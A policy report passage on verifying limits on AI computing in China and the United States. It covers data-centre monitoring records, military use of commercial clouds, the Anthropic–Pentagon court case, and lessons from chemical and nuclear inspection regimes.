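*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, pointed out that Chinese officials had already projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. Trivium also considered the sum small, at about $60 billion a year compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026.

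Inspectors would care more about who runs the data centres than about the size of the plan, which is what the objection concerns. If two state companies operate most new sites, the sceptics' argument about state ownership will apply to a larger share of China's AI computing. Inspectors would also deal with fewer companies, which would probably keep their records in similar formats.

### What moving work does to an inspection

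How quickly a job can move depends on its type. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up one terabyte, which a dedicated line carrying 100 gigabits per second could send in 80 seconds. If the second site already has a copy, software can redirect users' requests there almost at once. A hall that answers questions for a bank could start answering them for an army office, and so stop being a civilian site, within minutes.

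A large training run is harder to move, mainly because the operator has to find thousands of suitable chips that are linked to one another and idle at the same time. Software written for Huawei's chips does not run on Nvidia's without changes, which narrows the choice further. Copying the data is a smaller obstacle. To pause a run and resume it elsewhere, an operator has to copy the model and the working figures that the training software keeps for each weight, which together typically take up about 12 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need 12 terabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send on the same line. The training data may take longer, but an operator can send it ahead.

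Inspectors can still do some of their work one building at a time. Chips stay in place for months, so a count remains accurate after the inspectors leave. A very large training run normally occupies one or a few sites for weeks. But tenants can change from one day to the next, so a list of them may quickly become outdated. Civilian-only inspection depends on knowing who the tenants are, so pooled scheduling hampers it more than it would hamper inspection of every user.

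Scheduling also makes it easier to hide work. Before a routine inspection, the operator could send a security user's jobs to an undeclared site and bring them back afterwards, without moving any machines. The inspectors would see nothing suspicious in the hall. They might notice the transfer only if they could see records from before and after the visit, because it would leave a dip in the hall's activity.

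Some customers have a reason to keep their computing in one place. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) describes a satellite ground station in Lichuan, Hubei, that sends its data to the AI computing centre next door. The station's operator said that being so close made its work more efficient, more convenient and cheaper. Satellite images can be used to survey crops or to find ships, so inspectors might have questions about such a customer, but they would know which data centre to visit.

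Secrecy law also limits the problem. A carrier cannot lawfully send classified military work to an unapproved system, so such work should not be in a shared pool. Pooling mostly affects unclassified military work, contractors whose connection with the army is not obvious, and security users willing to break the rules.

### What the monitoring system records

On September 13, 2026, Xinhua reported that MIIT's computing platform now monitored capacity nationwide. The platform was a response to several problems, including that officials did not know exactly how much computing existed and that monitoring lagged behind events. It had connected only 10 provinces in August 2025 (Zhu 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). By the time of the announcement it was linking all 31, according to state television, and had collected billions of monitoring records.

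A province can be connected without every data centre in it being connected. A January MIIT notice, as summarised by state television, set a goal of automated monitoring of the 31 provinces and "key" computing companies by the end of 2026. The National Data Administration's trial platform covers less. It monitored 1,370 EFLOPS in June, about 72% of the national total at the time, and 1,450 in late August. The August figure is 66% of the 2,185 EFLOPS that existed at the end of June, so the platform was growing more slowly than national capacity. The capacity it did not monitor is equivalent to about 740,000 H100s.

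Operators have also had to fill in national surveys. For one in January 2025, Shanghai's economic commission told companies to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard 2.5-kilowatt racks (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). That is 250 kilowatts, enough for roughly 200 H100s, so any site big enough to train a leading model would be well above the threshold. A second survey that April covered the number of chips and the share made in China, and included sites under construction or planned. For that survey, the commission told companies that they could not normally change figures once submitted and that it would hold them to account for false ones.

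The most detailed published description of the monitoring data comes from Xiamen, a city in Fujian province. In November 2025 the city's scheduling platform issued *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* ("Unified interface document for the Xiamen computing scheduling platform"), which specifies the data each computing centre must send.

| Inspectors' question | What Xiamen's computing centres report | What is missing |
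|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are there? | An identity number, make, model and speed for every AI card, and the server that holds it | The number format behind the speed |
| Who are the tenants? | Each customer's name, registration code and industry | Customers who rent through a reseller |
| How much does each tenant use? | A daily total, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips, and 24 hourly readings of how busy its machines are | Which cards or which hall the tenant used |
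| What is the work for? | The contract, with its dates and value, and one of 13 uses such as healthcare or finance | Any military or police category |

These records include hourly readings, which are frequent enough to keep up with changes in a site's status, and daily totals, which could help verify a limit on training. Xiamen measures usage in units of 10^15 operations per second. Performing 10^25 operations in 30 days would take about 3,900 of these units running at full theoretical speed. If the records show that a customer never rented more than 1,000 units, it cannot have completed a run of that size at the site in a month. Inspectors could reach this conclusion without learning who the customer was or what it was doing. They would need records from other sites to rule out a run split among several.

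The records show that a company used the centre on a given day and which cards the centre has, but not which cards the company used. This gap matters most for separability. If a site has an open hall and a closed one, an inspector could not tell from this data which hall a security user's job ran in. The operator's scheduling software would normally have that information, since it cannot start a job without choosing the machines.

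It is also unclear how much of the detail Xiamen collects reaches the national level. Under MIIT's plan for the nodes, regional systems will collect information from data centres, resellers, schedulers and applications, then pass it to the national node, but the plan does not list the individual items. Other cities may ask for less than Xiamen does.

### Military sites in the records

None of the published documents mentions military data centres, but the wording suggests that they are excluded. MIIT's action plan applies to "public computing power". In its explanation of the plan, the ministry uses this term for the resources that different operators are to connect so that customers can find and use them. In Xiamen, every report must label the machines as a "public" pool. The Shanghai survey notices went to companies, including the telecom carriers and cloud providers. An army computing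 centre that serves only the army does not fit any of these descriptions.

If military sites are outside the system, the reported national total of 2,185 EFLOPS probably does not include their computing. A limit on excluded computing set as a percentage of that total would then be calculated from too low a figure.

An army unit or defence contractor that rents from a carrier's public pool should by default appear in the ministry's records like any other customer, though an unpublished rule might exempt it. A closed hall at a carrier's site might not be in the records at all, but an ordinary chip count could help reveal it. If inspectors count 12,000 AI chips in the building and the records list 10,000, the operator would have to explain the missing 2,000, perhaps by pointing to the closed hall.

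Beijing would have to agree to share any of this data. The Shanghai commission's survey notice forbids companies to leak or sell it, and the Xiamen reports are encrypted in transit. The operators write the records, and the government under inspection holds them. Xiamen requires a digital signature on each report, which shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents were true. Records from before an agreement deserve more trust than later ones, because operators compiled them for China's own planners, not for foreign inspectors. Even so, local companies may have exaggerated their capacity or use to please officials.

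### Chips that the tenders do not name

Without access to those records, outsiders have tried to estimate the carriers' computing from their purchases. The carriers publish large server tenders, but these rarely identify the key components. China Telecom's order for 40,000 servers in June 2026 had a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan. The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) reports that the order included 28,000 machines with Arm processors, linked to Huawei's Kunpeng range, but that the notices did not name the processor in any of them. Huawei did not bid, but all six winning suppliers had public links to its products.

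This order is of little use to an AI inspector in any case, because it was for general-purpose servers. The budget was about $42,500 per server, not much more than the 2025 price of one H100, and training servers usually hold eight such chips. China Mobile's tender for nearly 63,000 servers in April, and China Unicom's for 87,000 in 2025, also appear to have been mainly for ordinary computing. Including these orders in an estimate of AI capacity would greatly overstate it.

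Tenders for AI machines are more relevant but can be almost as vague. One package in China Mobile's 2025–26 tender specified only CANN, the software that runs on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and three Huawei partners won it, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). The Ascend 910C is roughly twice as fast as the 910B, so the same number of cards could provide very different amounts of computing power. Some sites also mix suppliers. A China Telecom data centre in Xining, western China, has chips from Alibaba's chip unit and at least four other Chinese companies.

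Inspectors who could enter the building would not need the tenders. They could read the model off each card, or check a sample against the operator's reported list. They would still need an agreed speed for each model. That is harder to settle for new Chinese chips than for Nvidia's, which independent engineers have tested widely, and the move to at least 80% domestic technology would make it a bigger part of the job. The Xiamen specification calls for the highest speed in a chip's range, so any limit based on the records would be cautious. But it does not specify a number format, so an operator could list one chip's 8-bit speed beside another's 16-bit speed.

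### Placement logs and named halls

A placement log would do most to settle whether one building can be inspected separately from the rest of the network. It would record each job's customer, the cards it used, and when it started and stopped. Xiamen already collects the customer and card data, so the operator would only have to link them, although resellers would also have to pass on their customers' names. With a few months of logs from a declared site, inspectors could see how often its tenants changed and whether jobs left just before a visit. They would have to check the logs against the machines, because an operator could falsify them.

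The other remedy is a rule that restricts security users to particular sites. The software that schedules large computer clusters can already restrict a customer's jobs to certain machines, and cloud companies routinely use this feature for customers who pay for dedicated servers. China's secrecy law has a similar effect for classified work. A rule for declared sites would extend that restriction to unclassified work by the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and the defence industry, if the agreement covered all four.

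Beijing might object that a published list of military halls would also serve as a list of targets, so the carrier could instead list the halls that never accept security users. Military work could run anywhere else in the network without anyone disclosing where. Inspectors would visit only the listed halls and check that the scheduler had kept to the restriction. A contractor that hid its army connection could still use a listed hall, but the carrier could no longer send a known security user there just because the hall had free machines.

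Even without an agreement, MIIT could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing the national version of Xiamen's specification, which would show whether the central records link customers to halls and whether any customers are exempt. It could also publish the share of computing jobs that run outside the customer's own province or on another company's machines. If the share is a few percent, the data centre is still the right place to begin an inspection. If it approaches half, inspectors would learn more from the schedulers' databases than from any single site.

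## Whether American data centres are easier to separate from military work

An agreement that sent inspectors to Chinese data centres would also send them to American ones. Suppose American companies keep military work in separate buildings while China's carriers mix it with civilian work. If the agreement covered only civilian sites, inspectors could enter nearly every commercial site in the United States, while Beijing could keep them out of its mixed sites by calling those sites military. If both countries mix military and civilian work to a similar degree, both have the same loophole.

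*Soldiers without uniforms*, an opinion article in Daily Sabah, argues that neither China nor the United States still has a purely civilian AI company. The Chinese state mandates the mixing of civilian and military work, while in the United States it comes about through contracts and legal pressure. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the gap between civilian and military uses of AI "unusually small", so that armies can easily adapt civilian advances. Both arguments are about companies and technology, but inspectors also need to know where the work runs, because a company can serve the army from one building and everyone else from another.

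### What the Pentagon rents

The main contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply it (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The four compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. DefenseScoop reported that military bodies had ordered more than $3 billion of services before the end of 2025. The Navy placed orders with Google and Oracle in December 2025 (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*). By June 2026 it had orders with all four companies, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

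The Missile Defense Agency is paying Amazon $397.6 million for two and a half years of "off-premise" cloud services, meaning that the computing happens at the supplier's site, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The Pentagon can hold back details of such orders for up to 90 days. After that, anyone can look up the supplier, the price and the number of bidders (in this case one), though the record does not give the address of the data centre. Published research on China's carriers describes no military order of this kind.

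In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a successor to JWCC. The new contract could last ten years and be worth up to $21.6 billion, and it covers work from unclassified to top secret, according to Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*. If spending reached that ceiling, it would average about $2.2 billion a year, or 0.3% of the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026. Contract spending and investment are different measures, and the military has other cloud contracts, but the comparison suggests that the military rents only a small part of American commercial computing. Inspectors could probably avoid all the computing it rents and still see most of what these companies own.

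An agreement that excluded police work as well as military work would also have to deal with Amazon's contract with the Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies include the border police. The department signed the contract in June 2026, and it is worth up to $2.56 billion, according to *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract* (Edwards, 2026).

### Government regions and ordinary ones

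Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, which they run more or less independently of one another. Amazon opened a region for US government customers in 2011 and later added "air-gapped" regions, with no connection to the internet, for secret and top secret work. Microsoft has similar regions, including some reserved for the Defense Department, and Google and Oracle also sell air-gapped systems.

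The Pentagon decides which of these a job needs by grading the information involved on a scale of "impact levels":

| Impact level | Information | Where the work can run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or not very sensitive | Ordinary commercial regions |
| 4 and 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Mostly government regions; some approved services in ordinary regions, with extra controls |
| 6 | Secret | Systems cut off from the internet |

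Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The top of this scale gives inspectors a real boundary. A secret region has its own machines, cleared staff and network, and the Pentagon has strong reasons to keep it separate. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would put AI on its level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use" (U.S. Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Officials did not say what the agreements were worth, when the work would begin or which models would be deployed first (WinBuzzer, *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*, 2026). But all of this AI should run behind the boundary, so an inspector in an ordinary Amazon data centre should not come across it.

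Government regions are a rougher guide to military work because their customers include civilian agencies, state governments and private contractors. An agreement that closed every government region would also close off a good deal of civilian work. Inspectors would also need the buildings' addresses, which companies do not usually publish.

The boundary between military and civilian computing is weakest for unclassified work. Google has approval to serve some government customers, including military ones, from its ordinary American regions. It relies on software and staffing controls, whereas its rivals built separate regions. The contract that will replace JWCC makes "encryption and logical separation" one of the supplier's tasks. Logical separation means that software keeps customers' work apart. The machines can be in the same rack, so an inspector walking through the hall could not see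 the separation.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified AI service, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and in September 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for its 3 million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week that month (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

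This may not take much computing. Suppose each of those users sends 100 requests a week and each answer is 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). That comes to 200 billion tokens a week, or about 330,000 a second on average and perhaps a million a second at busy times. If a server with eight H100s can produce 10,000 tokens a second, 100 servers with 800 chips could meet the peak. Heavy use of AI agents would multiply the number of chips needed. But on these assumptions, a commercial hall with 10,000 chips could serve every user of GenAI.mil with 8% of them, and its power use and chip count would look the same as before.

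An ordinary commercial cloud region has hosted military work at least once, though not for the American military. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it did not look at what its customers stored. In September, after an outside review, it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. By Microsoft's account, the company could not have told an inspector at the Dutch site before August what the unit was doing there.

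The two countries treat shared machines more similarly than the sceptics suggest, because China's secrecy law distinguishes classified from unclassified work in much the same way. The American arrangement is easier to check because the companies sell separate regions as a product and describe them publicly. It is not known whether the Chinese army uses shared machines more than the American army does.

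### Private data centres on government land

Private companies are also starting to build on government property. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both have long histories of nuclear weapons work. In October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres on about 3,100 acres at five of its bases.

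A company could lease a site on a military base and run only commercial work there. Inspectors would still have to cross the base to reach it, and the base commander might reasonably object. If an agreement defined military sites by who owns the land, these buildings would be exempt from inspection whatever ran inside them, giving the United States the same loophole it fears China would use. Defining the exclusion by tenant or workload would close the loophole, though the host would need to provide an escort or a separate entrance.

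### Whether a company can refuse

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has gone to court over limits on military use of its models. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon also barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

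The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it under both. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the first, finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company through an "empty invocation of national security" (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had argued that it could not control Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The majority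 answered that the company shapes each new version through training. It also held that a supplier can be a risk under the law without having a bad motive.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at people who sabotage a product by deception, and objected to applying it to a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

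Both sides of the argument about China can cite this case. An American company publicly refused, kept refusing, and won one of its two lawsuits against the defence ministry. China Telecom seems unlikely to do the same, since SASAC owns it and the party chooses its chairman. But the American company suffered serious consequences for refusing, and if the ruling stands, other suppliers will know it. A company can also refuse only some uses. OpenAI accepted classified work and says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its contract prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans.

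The Anthropic case has a narrower meaning for an inspector, because the dispute was over what the military could do with a model, not over whose building it ran in. The Pentagon punished Anthropic by ceasing to be its customer, which made the company's computing more civilian. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the largest data centres, and all three signed the May agreements. The case does not settle whether one of them could refuse to house an American military workload, though Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 shows that an owner can turn away a foreign army.

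Washington can also compel companies. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make firms put government orders first. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that intelligence agencies can order to help with surveillance of foreigners, and critics warned that the new wording could reach data centre landlords. Companies that receive surveillance orders normally have to keep them secret, much as China's intelligence law requires. The American orders concern access to communications, and a company can challenge them before a special court, but it still could not normally tell an inspector about them.

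### The two systems side by side

| Feature | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Mostly private companies, some of them building on government land | State carriers, other state bodies and private companies |
| Whether military work has its own buildings | Usually for classified work; unclassified work may share ordinary regions | Classified work needs its own approved system; unclassified work may share the public pool |
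| Whether the firm can refuse | Yes, and it can sue, but it may lose government business | A legal duty to assist intelligence work, and no obvious independent court |
| Which contracts are public | Many orders, with supplier and price, after a delay; few details of classified AI agreements | Some notices, seldom for rented computing; classified contracts stay secret |

The United States does better on refusal and public contracts, which make an American company's statements easier to believe and give inspectors something to compare with its records. Ownership matters less than American debate suggests, since a private landlord can rent to the army as easily as a state one can. The row on buildings matters most to a civilian-only rule, and there the two countries differ in degree. If inspectors could close off only the classified systems in each country, the rule would be roughly even. It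 would become lopsided if Beijing could withdraw a whole site from inspection because of one army tenant, while Washington, having moved its secret work elsewhere, had no similar reason to withdraw any.

### When a shared data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of war gives both governments a reason to keep military computing separate from civilian computing. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, a civilian object becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a similar definition, which it reads more broadly to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort.

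The law has no separate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software can therefore be a lawful target even if most of its customers are hospitals and shops. During its 2026 operation in Iran, the US military used a targeting system that included Claude to help it strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Asia Times reported, citing an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Any data centre running that system would probably have met both tests, but one that handled an army's payroll probably would not have.

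Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of civilian data or online services, as opposed to deaths and physical damage. The protocol also requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. In 2023 an advisory board convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states and technology companies to apply the same principle to digital infrastructure.

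If inspectors certified a data hall as free of military work, the certificate might help protect that hall in a war but would also draw an enemy's attention to the uncertified hall next door. Governments would therefore have good reason to keep inspectors' findings confidential and to move military users out of any building they planned to declare.

### Evidence that would settle the comparison

The Pentagon could answer most of the question about American data centres by publishing its cloud spending by impact level and type of region. Contract records show which company got the money, but not how much of the work ran in ordinary commercial regions. If almost none of it did, American commercial sites would be separable in practice, and Washington would have grounds to demand the same of China's state-owned carriers. If a substantial share did, American negotiators who called mixed sites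 a Chinese problem would be asking Beijing for a separation that their own armed forces had not made.

The cloud companies could add a list of the ordinary regions approved for military work, including unclassified work. The equivalent for China would be the number of security users in the carriers' public pools, which the carriers could take from their customer registers. Neither government would need to name a tenant or a building. The two governments would first have to agree on who counts as a security user, because if only one country counted the police, the figures would be of little use for judging which had mixed civilian and security computing more.

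## How inspectors have handled mixed civilian and military sites

No inspector has yet had to separate military from civilian computing, but nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Reprocessing plants chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in power stations or bombs. A pesticide factory could make some of the ingredients of nerve agents. Governments have negotiated detailed rules for inspecting such sites without exposing unrelated secrets. India has also separated the civilian and military parts of its nuclear programme, which had developed together.

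### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone, so it has no military exclusion. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team that includes no nationals of either state. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rules for these inspections.

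The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. It can propose a wider perimeter than the accuser requested, and if the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the wider perimeter applies. The host must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so with the minimum notice it could have five days between learning the location and letting them in. The deadlines are shorter for sites already declared under the convention. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and for most of these sites the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours.

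The rules are meant to keep evidence from leaving in the meantime. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the area. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They can check departing vehicles, but they cannot search people or their private cars.

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate access place by place. The host may:

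- remove sensitive papers and cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems and switch off instruments that show data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- ask inspectors to pick a certain number or share of the buildings, or of the rooms in a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all;
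- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

Limiting the analysis to a yes-or-no answer protects many of a site's secrets. For example, inspectors can test a swab from an army laboratory's bench for nerve agent without learning the formula of a new rocket fuel developed there.

Letting inspectors choose the rooms works because the host has to decide where to hide something before it knows which doors they will pick. If a building has 20 sensitive rooms and one holds evidence of a violation, inspectors who choose five have a 25% chance of finding it. If three rooms hold evidence, the chance is

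1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16) ≈ 60%

The host keeps 15 rooms closed in either case. The calculation assumes that the evidence stays where it is once the inspectors have chosen.

### Who has to prove what

The convention obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it keeps inspectors out of a room or covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the room or machine is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it could lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

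The host must explain itself, but it only has to make a reasonable effort, and refusing access does not count as proof of guilt. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, collect only facts relevant to the accusation, and finish within 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do their job.

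Nobody knows how well these rules work against a government that is hiding something. In July 2025 the OPCW's director-general reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). Members have instead requested other kinds of missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW has also dealt with members' failings through informal clarification and technical help, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023).

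The OPCW trains its inspectors for challenge inspections, including in exercises with real chemical agents, but by the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named the border points that inspectors should use. Requesting a challenge inspection also means publicly accusing another member. The accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing and might be accused in return, which is probably part of why no member has requested one in 28 years. It would therefore be unwise for an AI agreement to rely on challenge inspections to catch cheating.

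### Managed access under the nuclear rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks known as safeguards to verify that nuclear material declared as civilian stays in civilian use. In 1997 its governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for nuclear activities a government has not declared. A government that accepts the protocol describes every building on its nuclear sites, and inspectors may visit selected places to check. The text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

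Article 7 lets a host ask for managed access for three reasons: to prevent the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The host can also name in advance the places where it may want managed access, so there is less to dispute when inspectors arrive.

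| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the border | Normally 24 hours; two hours or less for another building during a visit already planned |
| **Accepted reasons for limiting access** | National security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Weapons know-how, safety and physical protection, commercial secrets |
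| **What the host owes in return** | Every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the accusation | Arrangements that still let the IAEA give credible assurance |
| **If the host cannot give access** | Other ways of answering the accusation | For many places, other means or, for some sampling, a site next door |

The nuclear rule is stricter in one respect, because a chemical weapons host can meet its duty by trying hard enough, while Article 7 requires that the IAEA still be able to answer its question. If the IAEA cannot, it has no basis for a favourable conclusion.

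The Article 7 list does not include national security. Most countries that accept the full model have promised not to make nuclear weapons, so in principle they have no weapons plant to hide. For the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, the IAEA's board asked only that each adopt the measures that the country itself had identified as useful. Governments with buildings that are partly weapons sites could leave them out, so the Additional Protocol offers little guidance on how to inspect such buildings.

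### How India sorted its nuclear plants

India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and was short of uranium. In July 2005 the Bush administration offered to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and placed the civilian ones under safeguards. India's Ministry of External Affairs published the country's response in March 2006 in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*.

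The Indian government described its weapons programme as an "offshoot" of research on nuclear power, "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". The same scientists and laboratories had often served both. India is the nearest precedent for military-civil fusion at a data centre, but its civilian and military programmes were joined from the start, whereas China's leaders have been trying to bring two separate sectors together.

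India put a nuclear plant on its civilian list only if the plant would do no work of "strategic significance" after civilian and military facilities were separated. The overriding test was whether inspections would harm national security. India also left out any plant inside a larger strategic site, even if that plant did not normally do strategic work. It did not count a reactor as civilian just because it supplied electricity to the public, since every power reactor needs a grid connection to run smoothly. These judgements were "solely an Indian determination".

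The rule about strategic sites shaped what India did at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai, its main site for weapons research. The centre had a small research reactor, Apsara, with a fuel core bought from France. India offered to move the core out of the centre and put it under safeguards elsewhere, rather than let inspectors in. It also agreed to shut another reactor at the centre, CIRUS, which had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

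| Type of plant | Offered for safeguards | Kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power reactors, running or under construction | 14 | 8 |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | None | Both, at Kalpakkam |
| Reprocessing | One plant at Tarapur, part of the time | The others |
| Fuel | Parts of the Nuclear Fuel Complex and two stores for used fuel | Enrichment |
| Research institutes | None; India called nine of them civilian but irrelevant to safeguards | The Bhabha centre |

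India gained some credit for plants that inspectors would have seen anyway. Four of the 14 power reactors were already under safeguards, and two more were being built with Russian help, so the plan added eight reactors of 220 megawatts each. By India's figures, it would raise the share of the country's ordinary nuclear generating capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%. The nine research institutes included the Tata Memorial Centre, a cancer hospital.

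India took years to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest. Lists published by the IAEA show that it offered the two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam for safeguards in October 2009 and a reactor at Narora in December 2014. In December 2018 the government told parliament that 26 facilities were under safeguards, made up of 14 working power reactors, four under construction, and eight fuel plants and stores (Department of Atomic Energy, *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*, 2018). Another eight working reactors, four under construction and every other nuclear facility were outside safeguards. India was still adding to the list in January 2023. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days for declaring AI chips, which looks short by comparison, though chips are much easier to move than reactors.

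### Part-time safeguards at Tarapur

India would not put its reprocessing plants under permanent safeguards, but it wanted to reprocess used fuel from safeguarded reactors. It therefore accepted safeguards at the Tarapur plant in "campaign" mode. A campaign is the period between two wash-outs, in which operators flush the remaining nuclear material from the equipment. Inspectors cover the plant while it handles safeguarded fuel and leave afterwards.

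The details are in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), which covers any Indian site for as long as it holds safeguarded material. In outline, a campaign works like this:

1. India notifies the IAEA that it intends to send safeguarded fuel to the plant, and gives it a chance to review the plant's design. If India considers design documents sensitive, inspectors read them in India and take no copies away.
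2. The fuel can move only after the IAEA confirms that its inspection arrangements are ready.
3. Until the fuel leaves the storage area, inspectors can be confined to that area.
4. Operators measure safeguarded and other material separately where they can. Where they cannot, all the material in the campaign comes under safeguards.
5. Afterwards, India and the IAEA agree which part of the output stays under safeguards, allowing for normal processing losses.

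Suppose a campaign mixes fuel containing 80 kg of safeguarded plutonium with fuel containing 120 kg that is outside safeguards, and the plant loses 1%. Inspectors would follow all 200 kg through the process. About 79 kg of the output would stay under safeguards, and India could use the other 119 kg as it liked. Safeguards apply to an amount of plutonium, regardless of which reactor a particular gram came from. The agreement also lets India take material out of safeguards by placing an equivalent amount of the same element under them.

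Part-time inspection can be enough at Tarapur because the agreement only protects civilian material from being used for weapons. India is otherwise free to make weapons, so inspectors do not need to know what the plant does for the rest of the year. Part-time inspection would not be enough to enforce a cap on the size of AI training runs, because a government could do the forbidden run in the weeks when inspectors were away. If the purpose of an AI agreement were to check that a declared civilian project followed common rules, inspectors could be present only while the project was running.

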